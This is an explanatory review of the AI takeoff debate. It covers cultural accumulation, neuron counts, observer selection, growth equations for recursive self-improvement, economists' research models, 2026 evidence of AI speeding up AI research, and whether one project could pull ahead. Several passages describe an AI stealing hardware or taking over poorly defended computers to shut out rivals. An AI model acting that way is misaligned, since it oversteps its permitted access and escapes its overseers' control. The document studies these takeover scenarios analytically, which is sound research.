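Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues tested part of the idea in *Sociality Influences Cultural Complexity* (2014). A hundred volunteers learned an unfamiliar image-editing task over ten "generations". Those who could learn from five predecessors accumulated much more skill than those who could learn from only one. It is less clear how well the model explains prehistory. In *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and colleagues dispute the archaeological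 evidence that larger populations had more complex technology.

Comparisons with apes suggest that young children are especially good at learning from others. For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tasks about space, quantities and causes, children and chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and orangutans 59%. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children got about 74% right and the apes only 33% to 36%. The tests may have favored the children, since human experimenters ran them and the children had grown up among people.

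Lewis Dean and colleagues looked for accumulation directly in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012). They gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a three-stage puzzle box, in which each stage built on the one before and gave a better reward. Only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage after 30 hours, whereas at least two children had reached it in five of the eight groups of children after two and a half hours. The children taught and copied each other and shared their rewards, which the other animals rarely or never did.

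Chimpanzees can still copy some skills that they fail to invent. In *Chimpanzees Use Social Information to Acquire a Skill They Fail to Innovate* (2024), Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues describe leaving a puzzle with 66 chimpanzees for three months. None of them solved it, but after the researchers trained one animal in each of two groups, 14 others learned the skill. This makes the human advantage look more like a difference of degree, which is all that Henrich's model requires.

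If much of the human advantage came from crossing this threshold, AIs may not be able to repeat the gain. Yudkowsky responded to this objection in 2013 by suggesting that humans might be only slightly past the threshold. People pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, whereas AIs might copy themselves and transfer complete skills. He also noted that the printing press seemed to bring larger gains than writing had, even though people could already accumulate knowledge before it. But he acknowledged that going from no accumulation to a little might matter far more than going from a little to a lot.

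Pope rejects the analogy with AI training in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He argues that human abilities could suddenly grow much faster than genes changed because culture let people pass on learning that would otherwise have died with them. AI training has no equivalent limit to remove, because the process that improves the model also stores what it learns, and language models learn from humanity's accumulated writing from the start. This is a strong objection to expecting the same jump for the same reason. It is weaker for an AI that learns a great deal while working but cannot yet pass it on, since removing that limit might bring a similar gain.

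### Brain size and neuron counts

Newer counts of brain cells support Yudkowsky's view that the human brain's hardware is not extraordinary. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues turned the brains of four men into a uniform liquid and counted the cell nuclei in samples. They found an average of 86 billion neurons, about as many as expected for a primate brain of that size. Researchers have since made similar estimates for other large-brained animals.

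| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 28 billion | about 7 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | no comparable count | about 37 billion |

Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, and a little over twice as many in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles much of reasoning. But elephants have three times as many neurons as humans, nearly all of them in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement. Pilot whales seem to have more than twice as many cortical neurons as humans, although researchers counted them using a different method. Neuron numbers alone evidently do not produce technology. Having hands, living on land and learning well from others also help.

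Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the human brain is three times too large for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex six times too large. Both figures now look doubtful. Herculano-Houzel argues that our brain is about the right size for a primate of our weight if you exclude the great apes, whose bodies are unusually large for their brains. Chad Donahue and colleagues, in *Quantitative Assessment of Prefrontal Cortex in Humans Relative to Nonhuman Primates* (2018), found that the prefrontal cortex's share of the cortex's grey matter is only about 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. That is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's figures, which imply that the prefrontal cortex takes up twice the expected share of the brain. Both corrections make the physical difference smaller, which slightly helps his argument that small changes can have large effects.

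Fossils suggest that hominin brains grew gradually. Thomas Püschel and colleagues report in *Hominin Brain Size Increase Has Emerged from Within-Species Encephalization* (2024) that most of the increase happened steadily within species, not in leaps between species.

Technology advanced less steadily. For *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity...* (2024), Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps that ancient people needed to make stone tools. Until 1.8 million years ago, toolmaking sequences had at most six steps, no more than apes or untrained people can work out for themselves. They reached at most seven steps by 600,000 years ago and then rose to as many as 18. Paige and Perreault see this rise as a sign that people had begun to build on inherited knowledge. Together, the two records suggest that steady changes in the brain eventually made a much faster process possible.

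### Only successful planets have observers

Every species that studies its own origins will find that its ancestors became intelligent, however unlikely that was. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) ask how far this undermines arguments from evolution. They imagine that intelligence arises on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find an unbroken line of improving brains in their past, and might wrongly conclude that brains are easy to improve.

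Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Shulman and Bostrom describe a fair coin toss that creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of these people learns that they are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample of all the observers who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that one's own existence favours hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before the room number is considered, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

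The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because many more observers like us would then exist. The self-sampling assumption doesn't settle the question, since every observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, however hard that is. Anyone who accepts only the self-sampling assumption has to look for evidence in the details of the evolutionary record.

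Complex brains evolved several times. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses developed memory and tool use independently. Crows and elephants also became intelligent on separate branches. Intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but this selection effect doesn't guarantee that it evolved on other branches too. These other cases are therefore evidence that complex brains are not extremely hard to evolve once nervous systems exist. They don't show how hard it is to get from a crow or an elephant to a human.

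Timing helps with that last stretch. Shulman and Bostrom define a hard step as one that would take longer, on average, than the whole period in which the planet can support life. They compare evolution to people who have an hour to pick several locks, when only those who succeed ever report their times. Among the successes, a lock that normally takes 10 hours and one that normally takes 100 will have taken about equally long. Hard steps should therefore be spread fairly evenly over the history of a successful planet. If a planet completes n of them in time, the chance that it does so within the first fraction f of its habitable period is

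f^n.

If the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain, then 80% of that time has passed (f = 0.8). With seven hard steps, 21% of successful planets would finish as early as the Earth did, and with twenty, about 1% would. A large number of hard steps is therefore unlikely, and two of them are very unlikely to fall close together. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

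Yudkowsky used the same model to argue that the passage from *Australopithecus* to humans was too short to contain a hard step. This conclusion is a little too strong. A lucky change could have happened in the last few million years if it had already been possible in earlier animals for hundreds of millions of years. But if it first became possible with apes, it would be a strange coincidence for it to happen so soon.

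The model also doesn't account for evolutionary dead ends. If most planets quickly evolved a kind of nervous system that could never support human intelligence, and this kind then occupied every suitable niche, the few successful planets would still have an ordinary timeline, with no sign of how lucky they had been. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers might face similar dead ends, though people can abandon a design and start again more easily than evolution can.

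Observer selection also weakens Yudkowsky's argument from the lack of close rivals. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the first species to reach human intelligence may prevent others from doing so, as humans did when they drove other species to extinction. Most civilizations would then find themselves alone at their level, whether or not the last improvements in intelligence were harder than the earlier ones.

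### What one case can establish

Human evolution shows that a large and, by evolutionary standards, sudden gain is possible. It refutes the claim that every gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware. It does not show how often improvements to a mind lead to gains like this. Octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved better brains without taking over the world, and so did our own ancestors for hundreds of millions of years.

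To estimate the probability of a sudden gain in AI from this case, one has to decide which parts of the two cases correspond. Christiano compared natural selection to developers' desire for useful products, but developers do not train for usefulness alone. They first train a language model to predict text, and its skill at programming or arithmetic can improve abruptly as a by-product. Developers may also change what they reward from one year to the next, much as selection pressures changed for hominids. But they test their models constantly and notice useful by-products much sooner than evolution could select for them.

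The two cases also have different timescales. In 2021 Yudkowsky described the last 10,000 years as the time in which humans went from being mediocre at improving their mental systems to being barely able to build AI. He called this period, which spanned 400 human generations, an eyeblink in evolutionary terms, and translated it into about a month of AI development, or possibly an hour. The result depends almost entirely on the choice of scale. If 50 years of AI research correspond to the five million years of hominid evolution, then 10,000 years correspond to about five weeks. If they correspond to the 500 million years since the first brains, then 10,000 years correspond to less than nine hours.

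The steps that are hard for engineers may also differ from those that were hard for evolution. Evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, because the intermediate forms are useless, but people build wheels easily. Yudkowsky therefore expected that improving a mind would be no harder for engineers than for evolution at any stage. He said he would be astonished if people took 80 years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, since evolution took far longer to reach *Homo erectus* than to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. His expectation is reasonable if the AI resembles a hominid. But language models could write essays and programs before they could do many things that apes find easy, so their progress need not pass through the same stages in the same order.

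An AI that improves smoothly might still cross the distance from ape to human quickly. Suppose a chimpanzee-sized brain could do at most a fifth of human work, even if evolution had selected it for that work, and a network three times as large could do all of it. Developers usually increase training data in proportion to model size, so training the larger network would take about nine times as much computing power. A company whose computing power quadrupled every year would cover that distance in about 19 months, without any jump in the trend.

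## Does self-improvement fizzle, explode or neither?

Hominids never redesigned their own brains, so their evolution cannot show what happens when a mind redesigns itself. In December 2008 Yudkowsky argued that an AI doing so would either stagnate or improve explosively, and that only a narrow range of conditions between the two would produce progress at a pace people could follow.

He allowed for two small loopholes. The relevant curves might all change just beyond the range people had observed, or deliberate research on intelligence might meet diminishing returns even though blind evolution had not. The second may not be small, since research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas.

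### Growth at different exponents

In Yudkowsky's bond example, growth was proportional to the amount already accumulated. A more general equation lets the strength of the feedback vary:

dy/dt = y^a.

Here y is the AI's ability, t is time, and the exponent a measures how strongly ability affects the rate of improvement. If a is 0, a more able AI improves no faster than a less able one. Starting from y = 1, the solution for any a other than 1 is

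y = (1 + (1 − a) × t)^(1/(1 − a)).

At a = 0.5 this becomes (1 + t/2)², so ability grows steadily and reaches 36 at t = 10. At a = 1 growth is exponential, and ability reaches about 22,000 at t = 10. At a = 1.5 ability becomes infinite at t = 2, although a real machine would run into physical limits before then. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − a) times as long as the one before, or 41% longer at a = 0.5 and 29% shorter at a = 1.5.

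Steady exponential growth therefore does require a to be exactly 1, and to that extent there is a keyhole. But growth doesn't have to be exponential to avoid both stagnation and explosion, since with any exponent from 0 up to 1 it continues indefinitely and never becomes infinite. By t = 10, ability reaches 11 at a = 0 and 1,024 at a = 0.9. Growth with an exponent slightly above 1 also looks ordinary for a while. At a = 1.1, ability becomes infinite at t = 10, but at t = 2 it is only 9.3, compared with 7.4 for exponential growth.

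No exponent makes ability level off, either; that would require an upper limit on what is possible. Even at a = −1, where an AI improves more slowly as it becomes more able, ability reaches 4.6 at t = 10 and keeps rising.

Yudkowsky expected an exponent well away from 1 because he thought an AI would feed the output of a whole chain of processes back into itself, and small departures from 1 compound along a chain. Suppose there are four links, and each raises its input to the power 0.9. The exponent for the whole chain is 0.9^4, or about 0.66. If each link has an exponent of 1.1, the chain has one of about 1.46. This makes exact exponential growth unlikely, but ability still grows substantially with an exponent of 0.66, reaching about 76 by t = 10.

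His better reply is that the equation does not fix the unit of time. His claim was about how progress would look to humans. If one unit is a day, an AI with an exponent of 0.5 becomes 36 times more able in ten days, which most people would call abrupt. If one unit is ten years, an AI with an exponent of 1.5 takes almost six years to double its ability for the first time. The exponent determines whether growth speeds up, but people also need to know the timescale to judge whether they could respond.

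By Yudkowsky's own account, human programmers do most of the early work, so progress begins at roughly their pace. Machines might work at almost any speed, but it would be no coincidence if their progress matched the human pace at first. How soon it exceeds that pace depends on the exponent and on slow steps such as training new models and building chips.

### Goetz's objection

Phil Goetz, a reader of the 2008 post, thought the keyhole claim was its most important and controversial part. He argued that knowledge speeds up its own growth only when people keep applying it to new fields. Researchers who stay with one problem, such as curing cancer or making faster chips, get logarithmic returns, so they need exponentially growing resources to keep making progress at the same rate. He thought an AI that studied only how to improve itself would also get logarithmic returns.

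Whether logarithmic returns cause a fizzle depends on what people are measuring. Suppose the AI's ability y is the natural logarithm of all the effort E that has gone into improving it, and the AI supplies new effort at a rate equal to its ability:

y = ln E and dE/dt = y.

Starting from 1, ability rises to about 3.3 at t = 10 and only 6.2 at t = 100. This is the fizzle Goetz expected. If each fixed gain in ability instead doubles the effort the AI can supply, so that dE/dt = e^y, effort grows exponentially. Ability then rises steadily, to 11 at t = 10 and 101 at t = 100, even though the returns are logarithmic, as in the first case.

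Chips illustrate the difference. Another reader observed that exponentially growing investment had produced exponentially better chips, and that performance had grown faster than investment. Goetz was right that each doubling of chip performance took more resources than the last. But if the chips had been doing the research, each doubling would also have provided more researchers.

Yudkowsky asked Goetz for a plausible source of negative feedback other than diminishing returns, which he thought history had almost ruled out. He suggested one from human economies, where bureaucracies expand in good times and add paperwork that slows growth. He saw no reason why an AI would have such a mechanism, or why it would not remove one if it did.

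Goetz answered that diminishing returns were powerful, and that nobody could judge their strength by intuition. He also suspected that an AI, like a society, would grow more complicated until it could barely manage its own complexity. He was willing to accept that an explosion was probable, but if Yudkowsky thought it almost inevitable, Goetz wanted equations with specific numbers, a fair demand that nobody could meet in 2008.

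### Programs that stopped improving

Yudkowsky's own examples of stagnation were the optimizing compiler and Lenat's program EURISKO. He thought both were far weaker than the people who wrote them, and that each soon used up the limited number of improvements within its reach. In his account, the compiler gets a single speed boost, perhaps 50%, and then never improves again.

EURISKO is harder to interpret. One reader had heard that the program never stalled and that Lenat just got bored of supervising it. Lenat then spent decades building Cyc, a huge hand-written store of common-sense knowledge, because he believed programs like EURISKO had too little knowledge about the world. Yudkowsky rejected that remedy, writing that without the right underlying algorithms, even a vast amount of programmed knowledge does nothing.

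EURISKO shows that a self-revising program can stall, but it was a single program running on computers from around 1980, so we can't infer from it how often more capable programs would stall.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky used the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for how much an AI improves its thinking by using it to get more computers, faster computers or better algorithms. He quoted the philosopher David Chalmers's proportionality thesis, according to which an increase in a system's intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

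Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes, using the multiplication factor k from Fermi's reactor.

- In an intelligence fizzle, k is below 1. An AI that invests an amount of work w in itself gains log(w), and reinvesting that gain adds very little. With natural logarithms and w = 1,000, the first figure is 6.908 and the next is 6.915, after which the figure hardly changes. People could build copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries would be gone, and millions of copies would achieve little more than one.
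- In an intelligence combustion, k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy. AIs gradually do more of the work and growth gradually speeds up. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed the description.
- In an intelligence explosion, k is well above 1 even over short periods. The AI rewrites its software, or buys or steals more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

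The condition about short periods comes from how Fermi's pile worked. About 0.6% of its neutrons came late, from fission products that took time to decay. For the prompt neutrons alone, which appeared at once, k was 0.9946, so the reaction could not have sustained itself without the late ones. Their delay kept the doubling time at two minutes. If k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

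AI development also combines quick and slow steps. Changing a program may take minutes, training a new model takes months, and building a chip factory takes years. If the quick steps can sustain growth by themselves, the takeoff may be sudden. If growth also needs the slow steps, they will set its pace, as the late neutrons did in the reactor, and growth will neither flatten out nor explode.

### How economists model automated research

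Economists who study growth had already written down an equation of the kind Goetz wanted. In the version that Erdil and Besiroglu use,

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(−φ) × I^λ.

A is the level of technology, I is research effort and c is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and φ measures how quickly progress gets harder as technology advances.

To apply this to automated software research, let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then grows in proportion to A, so

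dA/dt is proportional to A^(1 + λ − φ).

This is the equation from the start of the section, with a = 1 + λ − φ, so growth accelerates if λ is greater than φ. Researchers usually state this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/φ is the number of times software efficiency doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort.

The table shows what different values of r imply if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

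| r | Exponent a | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.5 | 2.8 times | about 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.19 times | about 12 years |
| 1 | 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 0.89 times | about 3 years |
| 3.6 | 1.72 | 0.61 times | about 15 months |

In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, estimated that r would be between 0.4 and 3.6 when AI takes over AI research, with a central value of 1.2. They thought it about 60% likely that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten. Erdil and Besiroglu's value for the US economy as a whole, 0.32, is below this range. Growth would accelerate on fixed hardware only if software research were far more productive than research in general.

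The range is wide enough to include both a fizzle and an explosion. But if the first doubling takes six months, values from 0.8 to 1.2 give takeoffs of between three and twelve years, so the keyhole for a gradual takeoff is not especially narrow. Yudkowsky's point about timescales still applies, because if the first doubling took two weeks, an r of 0.8 would give ten doublings in less than a year, even though each took longer than the last.

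The economist Phil Trammell told Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, that people had relied too heavily on this kind of model. It puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. A company can speed up an assembly line sooner by bringing in more engineers, but even an infinite number could make only limited progress in five minutes.

Trammell thought correcting for this could change the result in either direction. Human researchers are hard to coordinate because each understands only part of a large project and they exchange ideas slowly. AIs might be less limited, since a company could build one mind four times as large instead of hiring four people. He also warned that if firms spend more of their research money on taking customers from each other, productivity will rise less for each dollar, and an economist using this model would wrongly conclude that ideas had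 become harder to find.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

The calculation above assumes that software research needs only AI researchers. But they also have to run experiments, and a fixed stock of computers can run only a limited number at once.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* considers this problem and the months it takes to train each new model. It concludes that both would slow progress, but AIs could still create dramatically more advanced AIs within months on fixed hardware. The main reason is that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. If that continues, each generation of AIs can test more ideas on the same computers and train its successor sooner.

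*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a much less explosive conclusion. It uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An AI's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the AI completes half the time. In the paper's model, the time horizon grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of computing power. Halving the growth rate of computing power would halve that of time horizons, and if computing power stopped growing, time horizons would stop growing too.

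The paper's starting point is that OpenAI's computing power for research and the time horizons of its AIs both grew roughly exponentially between 2018 and 2025. But any two steady exponential trends will match like this, whatever causes them, and the number of researchers and the amount of money also grew in that period. The record therefore cannot show what would happen if computing power stayed fixed while AI labour grew, which is the case in dispute.

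Researchers also disagree about what software progress consists of. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of its speed by close to a factor of ten. Much of the progress may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this by training small models with different combinations of designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times as efficient. The largest of these models took only 10^19 operations to train, so the balance may differ in commercial models.

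Some algorithms help more when there is more computing power. If such algorithms account for much past progress, that progress came partly from the growing supply of computers, and software research on fixed hardware would achieve less than the record suggests. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as a plausible argument either for or against an explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

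In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, provided evidence for both sides. He wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to the growth of model capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. But he also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These statements are compatible, since a company may need enormous amounts of computing power to discover an algorithm that then lets it train models with much less. Forethought's scenario depends on whether AIs can learn to discover such algorithms with far fewer experiments.

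### Deep learning came first

After 2008, companies made rapid progress in AI by training neural networks on far more computers, without any AI rewriting itself. Yudkowsky had not expected this. In a 2021 conversation, he and Ngo discussed what it meant for the earlier debate.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, said the early writings had focused too much on one powerful abstraction, recursively applied optimization, and too little on how messy such abstractions become in the real world. He thought Christiano had made a strong case that AI would progress substantially before any takeoff driven by self-improvement.

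Yudkowsky acknowledged a mistake but described it differently. He had concentrated on recursion because it was his most powerful argument against Hanson, and he had missed that Hanson's objections could fail earlier, "in a more boring way". Developers could make progress on a problem by using 10,000 specialized chips on it. In his view, this did not make his arguments about recursion false; other things were also true and happened first.

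Ngo replied that the argument had assumed, without saying so, that nothing else would make recursion much less relevant. He said anyone who had known in 2008 that a surprising revolution was coming should have been less confident that recursion was the key to understanding advanced AI. Yudkowsky agreed that he should state such premises openly, but said he had always presented recursion as a way for AI to go far beyond human ability, not as the way to reach it.

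The 2008 post partly supports him, since it describes human programmers improving the AI until it can do significant work on itself. But nothing in the post suggests that AIs might become useful to hundreds of millions of people before that point. Yudkowsky still expected an AI well above von Neumann's level to improve itself explosively. He was less sure how far below that level an explosion could begin, and allowed that it might start with an AI less intelligent in some ways than a human.

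The deep learning years do not test this expectation directly, because people did nearly all the research. But they show that while people are in charge of the research, AI can improve for a long time at a pace people can follow.

### The pace of progress in 2026

AI now does a growing part of AI research, so recent data come closer to a test of self-improvement. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of how well the company's models predict text in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that this measure, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, is the key to understanding progress in AI. It is taken after a model's first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Lower values mean better predictions.

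overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely continuations, and the newer model as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.1. Pachocki thought AI might conceivably help bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

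Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one.

This looks like the beginning of an explosion, but the earlier line includes a long stall. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and November 2026 averages about 0.04 a year, which is only about twice the earlier rate. OpenAI also measured the loss on a small set of its own code, and Mowshowitz reports Ord's concern that the shape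 of the graph might be an artifact of measurement.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) proposed an explanation for the sudden fall that does not depend on AI speeding up research. gw noted that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president had described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. If the company then fixed its pretraining problems, it could have applied two years of ordinary human research and much unused computing power almost at once. gw did not claim to be certain of this but thought METR should have treated it as the default explanation. It fits the timing of the break well, and the published figures do not rule it out.

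Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of progress. Kaplan notes that it does not depend on the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks such as writing working code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Models therefore improved considerably in the years when loss barely fell, and someone who looked only at the loss would have mistaken those years for a fizzle.

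### How much of the speedup AI caused

Faster progress is evidence of self-improvement only if AI's own research caused it. Progress can also speed up because companies hire more people, buy more computers and find new training methods. As METR (2026) pointed out in July, crediting AI for a speedup requires estimating the contributions of human research and computing power and subtracting them.

METR tried to do this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with eleven weeks of access to staff and internal data. Scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate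 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. AI would then account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the main estimate, and progress without it would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate. This is the best available estimate of the feedback that Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about, but outsiders can hardly check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, and messier work may have sped up less.

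*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous author's running page of short posts, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused that speedup. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

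Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds a speedup around the arrival of reasoning models, though one of its four measures shows none. That measure gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. This suggests that part of the acceleration came from training on particular kinds of task. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025, so the two explanations may each be right about part of the period.

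Forecasts differ enormously depending on whether the speedup in AI research compounds. METR's *Notes* describe a model by METR's Thomas Kwa, who predicted in February 2026 that AI would do 99% of AI research by about 2032. In November, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration.

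That finding counts against an imminent fizzle, but the absence of obstacles is not enough to support Cotra's extrapolation. One would expect a single doubling in the pace of progress early in an explosion, but also after a useful new training method that raises the pace only once. A second doubling would be evidence for an explosion if it took less time than the first and there was no other new method or surge in computing power to explain it.

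## Would the gains stay with one project or spread?

Even if AI research compounds, nobody has to fall behind. If ten companies each hold a tenth of the world's AI capability, and all ten double theirs every week, each will still hold a tenth after a year. To overtake the world, one AI must grow much faster than everyone else, and its rivals must be unable to copy whatever makes it fast.

Hanson therefore treated locality as the main question. In a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, he called it "the key point on which we've been waiting for you to clearly argue". He asked why, in a society with several AIs, one AI's discoveries would not soon reach the others, and why a hostile AI would use its discoveries for war when it could trade.

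### Early adopters gained less each time

Hanson drew on the same history for this evidence as for his growth forecast. In a November 2008 post reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, he observed that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other. The people who started farming and industry also gained a great deal, but the results were much less one-sided.

*Outside View of Singularity* suggests three reasons for this. One is that people share more information than other animals do. When lineages cannot share information, a useful discovery spreads only if the lineages that have it displace those that don't.

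Another reason was that people increasingly depend on one another, so a group that gets ahead also benefits its suppliers and customers. Hanson thought that Britain, which started the Industrial Revolution, gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained much more relative to outsiders.

He also pointed out that the economy now doubles in fewer generations. Assuming 25-year generations, his growth figures give about 9,200 generations per doubling for foragers, 36 for farmers and less than one for industrial societies. If a first mover's lead lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling, early humans had far longer to outbreed their rivals than early industrialists did.

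Hanson admitted that this last reason depends on how long a generation lasts. It could easily reverse with AI, since a program that copies itself in an hour could go through about 730 generations in a month. He considered the other two trends more robust and expected only moderate inequality from the next transition.

Later evidence makes the trend look less regular. Ancient DNA shows that the first farmers in Anatolia, the Levant and Iran descended largely from local hunter-gatherers, so no single people had displaced the others. But Anatolian farmers then migrated across Europe and supplied most of the ancestry of its early farming villages, so farming spread there more because farmers displaced the local hunters than because the hunters copied them.

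Britain also gained more on its neighbours than Hanson suggested. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated in 1982 that Britain's share of world manufacturing rose from 1.9% in 1750 to 22.9% in 1880, while Europe's share, including Britain's, rose from 23.2% to 61.3%. Britain's share of European manufacturing therefore rose from about 8% to about 37%. That was still far from taking over the continent, and Britain's share shrank after 1880 as other countries industrialized.

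### What chimpanzees could not copy

Hanson's explanation depends mostly on how easily others can copy an innovation. Useful genes rarely cross from one species to another, so when early humans acquired better brains, chimpanzees could not acquire them too, and the improvement could spread only as humans did. Human inventions also spread through imitation and conversation. Differences in language and culture slow this down, but enough information gets out to limit what the first inventors gain. Hanson asked what barrier would stop future innovations from spreading in the same way.

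Yudkowsky's dialogue had raised the same issue from the other side. Skeptic, who doubts that brains will change much, asks why chimpanzees won't share in the economy of ideas, since they are close relatives of humans and ought to be 95% as good at trading ideas. Skeptic also cites the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, by which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than anything the chimpanzee could ever give in return is worth. The reply is sound because Ricardo's law does not guarantee gains once the costs of trading exceed the benefits.

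Yudkowsky thought people would be in the chimpanzees' position. He was shocked that Hanson treated improvements to intelligence like ordinary productivity gains, as if Engelbart's mouse were comparable to a larger prefrontal cortex. People cannot install a better cortical algorithm or faster neurons the way they can pick up a mouse. He added that an AI advanced enough to upgrade a human brain could use the same resources to build a much better brain from scratch.

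This is a strong argument that people could not keep up, but it does not show that other AIs couldn't. Two AIs of similar design could exchange improvements far more easily than two people can exchange skills. Yudkowsky thought an economy of AIs trading improvements in this way was unlikely.

He had given some reasons about a week earlier, when Hanson listed the factors that determine how far the best competitor in a field outperforms the rest. On Hanson's list, leaked information and shared standards reduce the differences. The differences grow when winning once makes it easier to win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added several factors:

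- The more the competitors' designs differ, the more their results will vary, and the less likely they are to have common standards.
- Competitors share less when they have different values or care mainly about being first. Engelbart had more reason to share the mouse with fellow scientists than rival AI projects have to share their discoveries.
- Many people can use a good design at once, but an AI that takes over poorly defended computers can then keep other AIs out of them.

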